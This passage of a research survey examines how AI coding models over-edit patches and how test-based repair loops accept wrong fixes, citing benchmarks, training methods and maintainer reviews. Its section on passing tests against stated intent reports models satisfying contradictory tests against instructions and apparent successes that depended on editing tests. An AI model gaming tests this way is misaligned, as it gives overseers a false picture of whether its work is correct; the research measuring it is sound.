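In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two bugs into each of 400 Python functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks with tests. A typical bug replaces `<` with `<=` or shifts an index by one. The functions average about ten lines, and reversing the bugs changes at most two of them. For half of the functions, it changes only one token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark).

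Let $C$ be the broken function, $G$ the original and $M$ the model's repair. The distance $d(X,Y)$ is the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The excess edit distance is:

$$E(M)=d(M,C)-d(G,C)$$

Suppose a broken function has 100 tokens and the known fix replaces one of them, so $d(G,C)=1/100=0.01$. If a model replaces the same token but also adds 50 tokens of input checks, it makes 51 changes and its version has 150 tokens. Then $d(M,C)=51/150=0.34$, and the excess is $0.34-0.01=0.33$.

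One of the bugs is an off-by-one error that a one-line change fixes. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, which validate the input, convert data types, filter out missing values and resample a curve. Both fixes pass the function's five tests. Zhu and colleagues gave the same task to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose answers all passed, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

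The extra code can do harm even when the tests pass. Zhu and colleagues had a model classify 530 passing repairs with a very high excess, and it classified 35% of them as changing the function's outputs or side effects. In one case, the original function wrote CPU measurements to a file with one record per line, and GPT-5.5 changed the format to a single JSON array. A program that reads the file line by line would probably fail.

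Unneeded safety checks can also add bugs. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a message decoder that needed only to check that at least two bytes remain before reading a two-byte status. The model added six checks. One skips the message's timestamp if too few bytes remain, so the decoder reads the first bytes of the timestamp as the status. No test covers a message cut off this way.

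A high excess usually, but not always, means that a repair contains unnecessary edits. An annotator looked at 100 passing repairs with a high excess and found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes and 4 were unclear.

### Asking for smaller edits

Zhu and colleagues compared a basic prompt ending with "Fix and complete my function" with one that adds "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the addition lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131. For a model that only adds code to a 100-token function, this means about 15 surplus tokens instead of about 25. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, to 83.7%.

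The models that over-edited most improved most. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning went from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7 with high reasoning went from 0.075 to 0.059. The word "complete" in the basic prompt may also invite additions, so the improvement might be smaller if the basic prompt just asked the model to fix the bug.

The researchers tried other wordings on Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model:

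| Instruction | Repairs that pass | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Fix and complete the function | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Stay within three changed lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The three-line budget cut the excess code by about 80% without lowering the pass rate. But every known fix in this benchmark fits into two lines, so the budget never excludes one, while it would exclude many fixes for real bugs.

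Other results are mixed. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures precision, the share of a model's edits that the repair requires. Its main prompts ask for minimal edits. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points with other prompts, so its good score came largely from following that instruction.

Asking a model to make minimal changes can also cause more repairs to fail. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 this instruction for faulty programs in Verilog, a hardware description language. The share of repairs that passed and changed no more lines than the reference fix rose from 2.3% to 22.1%, but the total share that passed fell from 69.5% to 56.0%.

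### Training models to edit less

Ke and colleagues also show how training can cause over-editing. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training favours those with a high reward. When they rewarded only passing the tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to repair more Verilog programs but rewrote far more code. They then added a penalty for large edits, which applies only to correct repairs of programs that the model already repairs in most of its attempts.

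| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Repairs that pass | Repairs that pass and change no more lines than the reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for passing | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward for passing, minus a penalty for large edits | 68.7% | 68.1% |

The penalty removed almost all the over-editing without reducing correctness. If AI companies train their models mainly to pass tests, such training may explain part of the over-editing in frontier models. But the experiment tested only two small models, on bugs that a language model had inserted into single programs.

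Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example fixes. They started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In the reinforcement learning, a repair that fails gets a reward of −0.2, and a repair that passes gets:

$$r(M)=0.1-E(M)$$

A passing repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scores worse than a failing one.

After supervised fine-tuning, the model's pass rate was 93.2% on the kinds of bug in the training data but 45.8% on new kinds. Reinforcement learning reached 78.2% on the new kinds, with an average excess of 0.050. Supervised fine-tuning also damaged the model's general coding ability, lowering its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 32.6% to 17.7%. After reinforcement learning, the score was 33.2%.

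The habit of making smaller edits partly carries over to real bugs. On single-method bugs from Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java projects, reinforcement learning cut the 4-billion-parameter model's average edit from 51.9 tokens to 35.3, while the share of bugs it fixed stayed at about 7%.

Supervised training can lead to less unneeded code if it emphasises the code that should stay the same. *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares the broken and fixed versions of each training program and gives double weight to the tokens they share. It also trains on easier edits first. In one Defects4J bug, for example, a loop uses `break` where it should use `continue` to skip an option and move to the next one. The original model rewrote the surrounding logic and failed the tests. The model with ordinary fine-tuning fixed the bug but added an unneeded check for empty text. The PAFT model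 only changed `break` to `continue`.

With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Defects4J, PAFT lowered the average edit from 142.9 characters to 80.7 and raised the share of single attempts that succeeded from 5.8% to 10.1%. With ordinary fine-tuning, the average edit was 93.5 characters and 6.1% of attempts succeeded. When the model was asked for a minimal change without any fine-tuning, the average edit was 148.6 characters. The average edit lengths include only patches that passed, so each covers a somewhat different set of bugs.

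### Measuring which parts of a patch are needed

For repository issues, researchers often compare an agent's patch with the developers'. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 28 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Each system changed more lines on average than the developers did, and the median system changed about 2.2 times as many. But the extra lines might be useful tests, and the developers' patch might contain more than the issue required.

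Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, checked the parts of each patch instead. They split a successful patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. A block is needed if the tests fail without it. The necessity precision (NP) of a patch $\Delta$ with blocks $U$ is the share of its blocks that are needed:

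$$\mathrm{NP}(\Delta)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U} n(u)$$

Here $n(u)$ is 1 if block $u$ is needed and 0 otherwise.

In an example from the paper, the function `parse_date` raises an error on an empty text when it should return `None`. The test checks only this case. Suppose an agent's patch has four blocks:

| Block | Test result when only this block is undone | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Return `None` for an empty text | fails | yes |
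| Check the type of the input | passes | no |
| Rename a local variable | passes | no |
| Write a debugging message to the log | passes | no |

One of the four blocks is needed, so the necessity precision is 1/4.

The idea comes from delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt described in 2002. It removes pieces from an input that makes a program fail, as long as the program still fails. The same procedure can shrink a patch as long as the tests still pass. An NP of 1 means the patch is a minimal edit, as measured by the tests. Checking this for ten blocks takes ten test runs, whereas finding the smallest passing subset could mean testing up to 1,024 combinations.

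### What agents add to a repository

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to the developers' patches and to 7,660 successful patches that 18 models wrote with GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Of the models' patches, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 were for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. Without test files, the ratio was 1.09. In code alone, it was 0.86, so the models typically changed slightly less code than the developers. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits, documentation 13%, comments and formatting 5%, and unneeded code only 21%.

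A reviewer may welcome the tests. To check their quality, the researchers inserted small artificial bugs into the patched code. The agents' tests caught 68% of these bugs, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%. But the agent observed a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards in only about 9% of the patches with tests.

Most of the agents' code was needed, with an average NP of 0.887, compared with 0.864 for the developers' code. Single-block patches raise both averages, because a successful patch with only one block of code automatically scores 1, and half of the developers' patches have only one. Among patches with several blocks, the averages were about 0.75 for agents and 0.73 for developers, so roughly a quarter of the blocks were not needed to pass the tests.

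Models with similar success rates can leave very different amounts of unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each resolved about 81% of the tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded blocks of code per task and Gemini left 1.23. Only the three Gemini Flash models clearly left more unneeded code than the developers did.

On DeepSWE, whose tasks are to build new features, NP averaged 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers. The patches had about six times as many blocks, and code made up 58% of the extra edits. More successful models tended to leave more unneeded code (the rank correlation between success rate and NP was −0.59). On SWE-bench Verified, success rate and NP were unrelated.

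The debugging message in the `parse_date` example is unusual. On SWE-bench Verified, agents wrote only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks while exploring or debugging, and 83% while making the fix. A harness that cleans up after debugging would therefore remove very little. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests pass would also barely help, because most of the unneeded code has already been written by then.

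### Needed according to which oracle?

On SWE-bench Verified, a third of the developers' blocks of code were not needed to pass the tests. The tests probably miss some of the behaviour the developers wanted, since they are unlikely to have written so much code for no reason.

Goel and colleagues therefore built a stricter oracle. For each block that the tests did not require, a language model wrote short scripts that call the changed code. The researchers ran these scripts on the full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developers' version. They counted the block as needed if removing it changed the program's behaviour and the developers' version behaved like the full patch.

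Suppose the agent's patch for `parse_date` had a fifth block that returns `None` for text containing only spaces, and the developers' patch did the same. No test covers this case, so the NP according to the tests is 1/5. The stricter oracle also counts the fifth block, which raises the NP to 2/5.

The choice of oracle decides whether agents or developers write more unneeded code:

| What counts as needed on SWE-bench Verified | Agents | Developers |
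|---|---|---|
| Blocks that the tests require | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| Also blocks with untested behaviour that matches the developers' version | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| Also blocks with any other effect on behaviour | 0.978 | 0.970 |

With the stricter oracle (middle row), 12 of the 18 models score below the developers and none scores above. But this oracle favours the developers by design. Any of their blocks that affects behaviour automatically matches their own patch, while an agent, which never saw that patch, loses points for a different but reasonable choice. The oracle in the last row avoids this bias, but it also accepts features that nobody asked for.

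Of the agents' blocks that the tests did not require, 89% changed the program's behaviour. In 45% of cases, the developers' version behaved like the patch without the block, so these are probably the clearest examples of unrequested changes. In another 36%, the developers' version behaved like the full patch, so deleting the block would remove behaviour the developers wanted.

Whether a patch is minimal therefore depends on the oracle used to check it. If the tests are weak, a harness that requires minimal patches will delete correct code. It will delete almost nothing if the oracle treats any change in behaviour as a reason to keep code.

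### Deleting unneeded code afterwards

A harness working on a new issue doesn't have the benchmark's tests or the developers' patch, so Goel and colleagues tried two ways to remove unneeded code from a patch without them. In a self-audit, the model that wrote the patch, or a closely related one, had to justify every block and drop those it couldn't justify. In test-based pruning, the harness undid each block in turn and left it out if the agent's own tests and the repository's regression tests still passed. They then used the stricter oracle to check which of the deleted blocks were unneeded.

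| Result on SWE-bench Verified | Self-audit | Test-based pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted blocks that were unneeded (precision) | 66% | 46% |
| Unneeded blocks that were deleted (recall) | 36% | 67% |
| Patches that still passed | 98% | 89% |

Pruning finds nearly twice as large a share of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it deletes is needed. The 89% figure also makes pruning look safer than it is. Pruning could run on only 2,495 patches, because the others had no suitable test command or their tests didn't pass reliably. Of the 2,495, 1,468 had a single block of code, which the procedure never removes. The roughly 270 failures must all come from the other 1,027 patches, so pruning failed on about a quarter of the patches it could change.

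The shipping example from the previous section shows how pruning can delete needed code. Suppose an agent makes the new parameter optional with `abroad=False` and correctly updates the calls in `cart.py`, `invoice.py` and `refund.py`. The only test checks the cart. When the harness undoes the change in `invoice.py`, the test still passes, so the harness deletes that change and the invoice again charges 11 instead of 21. The harness deletes the change in `refund.py` for the same reason, which turns the agent's correct patch into an overfitted one.

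Using only the regression tests is worse still, because they passed before the fix and so can't show that it is needed. With those tests alone, just 22% of the deleted blocks were unneeded.

Better tests would eliminate most of the unneeded code. When the researchers deleted every block that the stricter oracle had marked as unneeded, all but 14 of 6,724 patches still passed it, so testing blocks one at a time rarely misses a dependency between two blocks. But the stricter oracle requires the developers' patch.

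Deleting only the blocks that both the self-audit and pruning reject helps little, because recall falls to 27% even as precision rises to 68%.

A more cautious harness could keep a removable block only if the agent supplies an input that gives a wrong result once the block is removed. For the change in `invoice.py`, a parcel going abroad would be such an input. This input is a counterexample to the deletion, and the harness could add it to the regression tests. The agent would have no such input for the debugging message, so the harness could remove it. Nobody has tested this procedure, and an agent could still supply an input for a feature that nobody wanted, so a reviewer would have to check the new tests.

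### Rewriting a patch to make it smaller

Pruning can only delete whole blocks, but some patches are long because the necessary code is clumsy. In one example from Luo and colleagues, a patch handled four security settings with four nearly identical `if` statements. A shorter version with the same behaviour uses one loop.

Luo and colleagues trained RECAP, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, to shorten patches. They trained it on 5,540 pairs of long and concise patches. It takes the issue, the relevant code and the patch to shorten as input. The researchers applied it to patches from four systems, including Agentless and SWE-agent. On average, the original patches changed 242% more lines than the developers' patches, and RECAP reduced this excess to 4%.

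The number of resolved tasks rose slightly, from 1,300 to 1,328 out of 2,000 attempts, because RECAP fixed 121 failing patches but broke 93 working ones. When the researchers kept a rewrite only if it passed the benchmark's tests, the total reached 1,415, but these tests don't exist for a new issue.

Models that were only prompted to shorten the same patches did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 142 resolved tasks, and the Qwen model without the special training lost 128. Luo and colleagues also had PRepair write new patches from the issue and the relevant code, without the original patch, and each system lost between 49 and 102 tasks. PRepair was trained only on single functions, so these results don't show that a penalty for large edits would fail in training a large coding agent.

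Telling repository agents to keep patches small also seems to have little effect. Among the 28 systems, those with an explicit instruction to do so changed 209% more lines than the developers, and those without one changed 191% more. However, the systems also differ in their models and tools, and builders may add the instruction because their agent over-edits. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues is stronger evidence because it changes only the prompt, but it covers short functions. Goel and colleagues planned to test prompts on repository tasks but did not do so.

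### How holes compare

None of these studies measures over-editing when the harness enforces holes. Zhu and colleagues come closest by asking the model to locate the bug first or to stay within three lines, but the model can ignore both requests. In the student programs, holes left the average tree distance about the same, but the system didn't enforce them either.

*Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) comes closest to a test of holes. It compares new attempts with repairs restricted to the lines that the tests point to. Its result is consistent with an earlier argument that fixed locations keep a model from exploring patches elsewhere. The comparison measures whether repairs succeed, not whether the restriction makes successful edits smaller.

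Data from Goel and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the effect, in repositories, of letting agents edit only the functions that the developers changed. This restriction would have excluded about 1,600 of the 3,753 blocks of code that the tests did not require, but also about 1,000 blocks that the tests did require, including alternative fixes in other places. More than half of the unneeded blocks were inside the permitted functions, where function-sized holes would not have prevented them. In practice, agents would adapt to the restriction, and a real localiser would choose some wrong functions.

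Smaller holes would rule out more edits, but even a one-line hole limits only where the model edits, not how much it writes. GPT-5.4 could have written most of its 60 extra lines inside one. The harness would also have to limit the code that fills the hole, for instance to one expression or three lines. If no code within that limit passes, the harness could raise the limit before moving the hole.

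Unlike prompting, training and pruning, enforced holes guarantee where the edit will be, even if the tests are poor. They don't guarantee that the code inside is needed or correct. Prompting for a small edit takes less effort and can't rule out the right location, so it makes sense even when the harness enforces holes. Training could make the model less likely to fill the permitted region with extra checks. Pruning suits projects with thorough tests, but elsewhere its deletions need review.

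The 400 functions from Zhu and colleagues would suit a direct comparison because the location and size of each fix are known. Researchers could give the same model the basic prompt, the request to preserve code, and enforced holes, then compare the pass rate and the excess on each function. Placing the holes first at the true locations and then at a localiser's guesses would show how much localisation errors worsen the results.

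## When tests and an issue description are the only specification

Holes, edit budgets and pruning limit how much a model changes, but the repair loop still stops at the first patch that passes its checks. For most bugs in ordinary software, those checks are the existing tests and perhaps a new test based on the issue description. The loop therefore accepts a wrong patch if it passes these tests.

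### How many accepted patches are right

Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt is right, and $\varepsilon$ the share of wrong patches that pass the tests. Assume for now that every right patch passes and that the attempts are independent. The share of accepted patches that are right is then:

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\varepsilon}$$

Suppose 10% of wrong patches pass the tests. If 20% of attempts are right, 1,000 attempts contain 200 right patches and 800 wrong ones, of which 80 pass. So 200 of the 280 accepted patches are right, or 71%. If only 2% of attempts are right, 20 right patches and 98 wrong ones pass, so 17% of the accepted patches are right.

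Running the loop for longer doesn't raise this share. On a bug with a 2% success rate, the loop will almost certainly accept a patch within 50 attempts, but that patch has only a 17% chance of being right. When bugs vary in difficulty, patches accepted later are also less likely to be right, because the loop has already accepted patches for most of the easy bugs. If half the bugs have a success rate of 20% and the other half 2%, then 55% of the patches accepted on the first attempt are right, compared with 32% of those accepted on the tenth.

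In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this pattern on short Python functions. They let models try repeatedly until a solution passed a basic test suite, then ran a much larger one. Weaker models' accepted solutions failed the larger suite more often, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they had. When the researchers also counted a penalty for each wrong solution, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even with free computing. In the example above, accepting a patch at the 2% success rate is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong patch is less than about a fifth of the benefit from a right one. At 20%, the harm can be up to 2.5 times the benefit.

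A stronger model is right more often, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that its wrong outputs also pass fixed checks more often. Figures in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) suggest how large the effect can be. The top agent on SWE-bench Verified at the time passed the benchmark's tests on 78.8% of tasks, but only 62.2% with a stricter set. If the stricter tests are right, 37.8% of its patches were wrong, and about 44% of those (16.6 of the 37.8 points) had passed the original tests. The 10% in the example is therefore optimistic for such an agent. Because the agent solved so many tasks, about 79% of the patches that passed the original tests were still right.

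### Repeated mistakes and badly placed holes

Real attempts at the same bug are not independent, and the effect depends on how they resemble each other. Suppose a model's wrong patches for a given bug all make the same mistake, and the tests catch that mistake for 90% of bugs. For those bugs, the loop continues until it finds a correct patch. Even if only 2% of attempts are correct, about 90% of accepted patches are correct, but the bugs whose mistake the tests catch take an average of 50 attempts each.

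Suppose a model fixes 20% of the bugs correctly on every attempt and writes a different wrong patch each time for the other 80%. With one attempt per bug, 71% of accepted patches are correct, as before. With up to ten attempts, 65% of the bugs in that 80% also end in an accepted patch, and the share of accepted patches that are correct falls to 28%.

Real models probably fall somewhere between these cases. Sending a failing test back to the model may also make matters worse, because the next patch is more likely to pass that test whether or not it fixes the underlying bug.

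Enforced holes can help by excluding wrong patches before the tests run. For the bug with a 2% success rate, 20 right patches and 98 wrong ones pass the tests, so 17% of the passing patches are right. If the hole excludes three quarters of those wrong patches and none of the right ones, the share rises to 45%. If it excludes the same wrong patches but also half of the right ones, the share rises to 29%.

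If the hole is in a place where no correct fix exists, a wrong patch may still pass weak tests, and the loop will then stop. A strong oracle would reject every patch there, so the loop would fail and the harness could move the hole.

### Overfitting before language models

GenProg, an early repair tool that uses a genetic search, produced few correct patches because its search space contained few. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in C programs, but *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found correct patches for only two.

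For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the patches produced the right outputs on the existing tests. Some test scripts had checked only that the program exited without an error code. Of the 110 patches that did produce the right outputs, 104 were equivalent to deleting functionality, for example because they removed a block or inserted an early return.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, whereas GenProg found 18 and 2. When they gave GenProg extra tests that exposed its wrong patches, it found no patches, probably because its search space rarely contained a correct one. A later tool, SPR, could express a correct patch for 20 of the 105 defects, but only three of those patches were in GenProg's search space.

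*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2015 study of the same kind of overfitting, by Smith and colleagues. A language model can write far more kinds of patch than GenProg could, so its search space usually contains a correct one, but the tests still have to distinguish it from the wrong ones.

### SWE-bench patches that behave differently

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines 877 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified, written by three coding agents. One patch concerns SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point with coordinates 1 and 2 raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". This happened because the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number returned an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true.

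The agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. The error disappears and the tests pass, but SymPy now also accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates. The developers instead corrected the condition to check whether the imaginary part is zero. Both patches change the same `if` statement, so neither better localisation nor a smaller hole would have prevented the mistake.

The first weakness Wang and colleagues found, which is easy to correct, is that SWE-bench runs only the test files the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests failed.

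Next, they had a language model write tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' patch, or the reverse. Such a test existed for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't always a mistake, so the researchers reviewed 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not tell whether the other 51 were correct, even with the issue, the tests and the developers' patch to consult. In 27% of the sample, the difference came from something the agent had added, and in 5% from something it had left out.

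Later studies have found more wrong patches. Yu and colleagues had a model write deliberately wrong variants of each developer patch that still passed the tests, then write new tests to reject them. For example, a variant might omit a type conversion. In a task about passing a database password to another program, 25 agent patches had made that mistake, and the original tests missed it because they used only text passwords. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-Gym, a collection of GitHub issues for training agents. They counted a patch as wrong only if two models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before.

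| Study | Passing patches | Stricter check | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents | All the developers' tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | Comparison with the developers' patch and manual review | About 11% (extrapolated) |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | New tests aimed at likely mistakes | 19.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,854 from a 9-billion-parameter model | Two models' judgement and a running counterexample | 26.1% |

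The agents and tasks differ, but the thoroughness of the check clearly matters too. An earlier attempt to strengthen SWE-bench Verified found better tests for only 10 of its 500 tasks and lowered the top agent's score by one point. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for half of the tasks and lowered the top score by 16.6 points. Their figure may be somewhat too high, because they used language models to help decide which variants were wrong. Zhang and colleagues' figure is more likely too low, because their rule misses incomplete fixes and they left another 37.3% of the patches undetermined.

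Some wrong patches change one part of the code but miss another that needs a matching change. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a change to Django's `escape` function, which makes text safe to display on a web page. The `urlize` function, which turns web addresses into links, has to change too, but the tests never run it. They check only the output of `escape`, so a patch that leaves `urlize` unchanged can still pass.

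### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers may also reject a patch that behaves correctly. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review patches as if deciding whether to merge them. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged.

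The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches they accepted for 34% of tasks would score 50%. These adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the benchmark's tests. By this measure, the projects would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Some rejected patches didn't solve the issue, and others solved it but broke other code. The rest were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, a fault that was more common with GPT-5 than with the newer Claude models. The review was more lenient than usual because the maintainers ignored missing tests, but it was also harsher because the models couldn't revise a patch after feedback as a human contributor would.

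The 68% baseline also shows that human review is an unreliable oracle. Maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. Most of these rejections were probably close calls, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) turned such judgements into a benchmark and tested newer models on it. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote 150 tasks and listed the faults that would stop them from merging a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Stronger models have appeared since. Cognition, which published the benchmark, sells a coding agent.

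In one FrontierCode task, the agent must add a function that prints warnings and use it throughout the code. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and the others directly. The output is the same as if every line had used the function, so no test of the output can detect the difference. But if someone later changes the function, for instance to add a timestamp, only the first line of each multi-line warning will change.

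*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 agent-written contributions after projects had merged them. Their odds of needing a follow-up fix were 1.62 times those of human contributions to the same projects. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Davis, 2026) found that projects merged 54.4% of agents' performance improvements and 73.3% of humans'. People may give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves, so these gaps may not reflect ability alone.

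### Passing a test against the stated intent

The wrong patches discussed so far may all come from the model misreading the task. A model can also satisfy a test that it has reason to know is wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this by changing tests so that they contradict the task description. For example, a test that should expect 4 might expect 5 instead. The model's instructions are to follow the description, to stop if a test is flawed, and not to edit the tests, so any pass violates the instructions.

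GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value in the tests was wrong, but only 2.9% of the short programming problems with the same kind of error. A second version of each task kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it. GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks in this version, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. These models are over a year old, so newer models' rates may be quite different.

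The instructions made a large difference on the short problems. With contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% when it was told to pass all the tests and 1% when it was told to stop and report flawed ones. On SWE-bench, a looser prompt raised its rate only from 54% to 66%.

Feedback from failed tests, a central part of the counterexample-guided loop, had a drawback here. Allowing several submissions raised the models' average success rate on the normal SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised their rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests reduced the rate on contradictory tasks to almost zero, though the models then solved fewer normal tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped the models from editing them without lowering success on normal tasks, but it didn't stop the models from satisfying the tests in other ways.

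*RepoRescue* (2026) found a similar problem in the ordinary work of making old repositories compatible again, presumably with newer versions of the software they rely on. When the researchers kept only the source code changes and discarded the edits to tests, 38% to 53% of Claude Code's apparent successes disappeared, depending on the model, compared with 4% for GPT-5.2 in Codex.

A harness can block edits to the tests and edits outside a hole, but it can't stop a model from writing code inside the hole that fits a faulty test. Giving the model a way to report the fault helps more. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 improved much less.

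### Tests that an agent writes for itself

When an issue arrives without a failing test, the agent can write one. Researchers usually accept such a test if it fails on the original code and passes with the developers' fix. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) uses a bug in how SymPy prints fractions to show that this standard is too low. SymPy left out the brackets around a denominator such as 1/X, which changes the value. For example, 6/(1/3) is 18, but 6/1/3 is 2.

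One generated test requires only that the output differ from the known wrong text. The developers' fix passes it, but so does a patch that simplifies this particular expression before printing and leaves the faulty check unchanged. A better test requires the exact output for two expressions, and that patch fails it.

The study gave tests of different quality to an agent with GPT-5-mini and compared its success with and without them:

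| Generated test | Resolved without the test | Resolved with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the right fix and rejects most wrong ones | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Accepts the right fix but also many wrong ones | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Rejects the right fix | 44.5% | 40.9% |

An agent working on a new issue can't tell which row its test belongs to. It also tends to misread the issue the same way in both the fix and the test. When one agent wrote both, both were wrong in 19.9% of tasks, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent. Passing the agent's own test is therefore weaker evidence that a fix is correct than passing a test written by someone else.

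CoHarden, a method from the same study, reduces this problem. The agent writes the test before the fix. The harness then generates faulty variants of the fix, and the agent tightens the test, and revises the fix if needed, until the test no longer accepts too many of them. This is a counterexample-guided loop for the test, in which each faulty variant that the test accepts is a counterexample. CoHarden resolved 69.4% of tasks, 8 points more than the same agent writing the fix and test together.

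*SWEPatchTest* ran the tests written by stronger models against 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. Benchmark tests had already sorted the patches into correct and incorrect.

| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Tasks with no errors at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

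The benchmark leaves out tasks that most models reproduced easily, so typical results would be better. But these tests rejected between a third and a half of the correct patches. If 200 of 1,000 patches were correct, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would accept about 100 of them, along with at most 91 of the 800 wrong ones. A little over half of the accepted patches would then be correct, compared with 71% in the earlier calculation, which assumed that tests reject no correct patches.

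In one task, a single test had both kinds of error. Users of Caddy, a web server, wanted to set several default network addresses. The developers' tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test did not. It also required an error when the setting is empty, which the developers' tests don't require. The issue mentions neither the order nor an empty setting, so the model had to guess.

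### Inferred properties and old behaviour

A tool can also infer a specification from how the program runs. ClearView, an older system that Qi and colleagues reviewed, observes normal runs, learns properties that always hold, and enforces them when an attack would violate one. It patched 9 of 10 security flaws, and at least 4 of the patches were correct. This works for attacks because normal runs show what the program should do, but not for bugs that affect normal runs. For instance, a tool that learned from the old `shipping` function would infer that the price depends only on weight, and would reject the correct fix for parcels sent abroad.

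A model can avoid this by also inferring contracts from text, but it then has to interpret the text. The dialysis study showed that even the requirements for a medical device can be read in several ways, and most bug reports are probably less precise.

Comparing the patched program with the old one, as CodeMender does for security patches, would also catch many wrong patches for ordinary issues. Of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues judged certainly wrong, 11 broke something unrelated to the issue. The SymPy patch is one of these, since the old program correctly rejected imaginary coordinates. Another six were partial fixes, which the comparison would probably miss because the remaining wrong behavior is the same in both versions.

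As with security patches, the comparison can also flag a correct fix, so a person has to judge the differences.

### Asking the user

Often the missing information is a single fact that someone on the project knows. Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of the 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks they judged had a test that rejects some correct fixes. Some tests call a function by a name that isn't in the issue, and others require an exact error message or behaviour that nobody requested. The researchers tried to repair such tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description.

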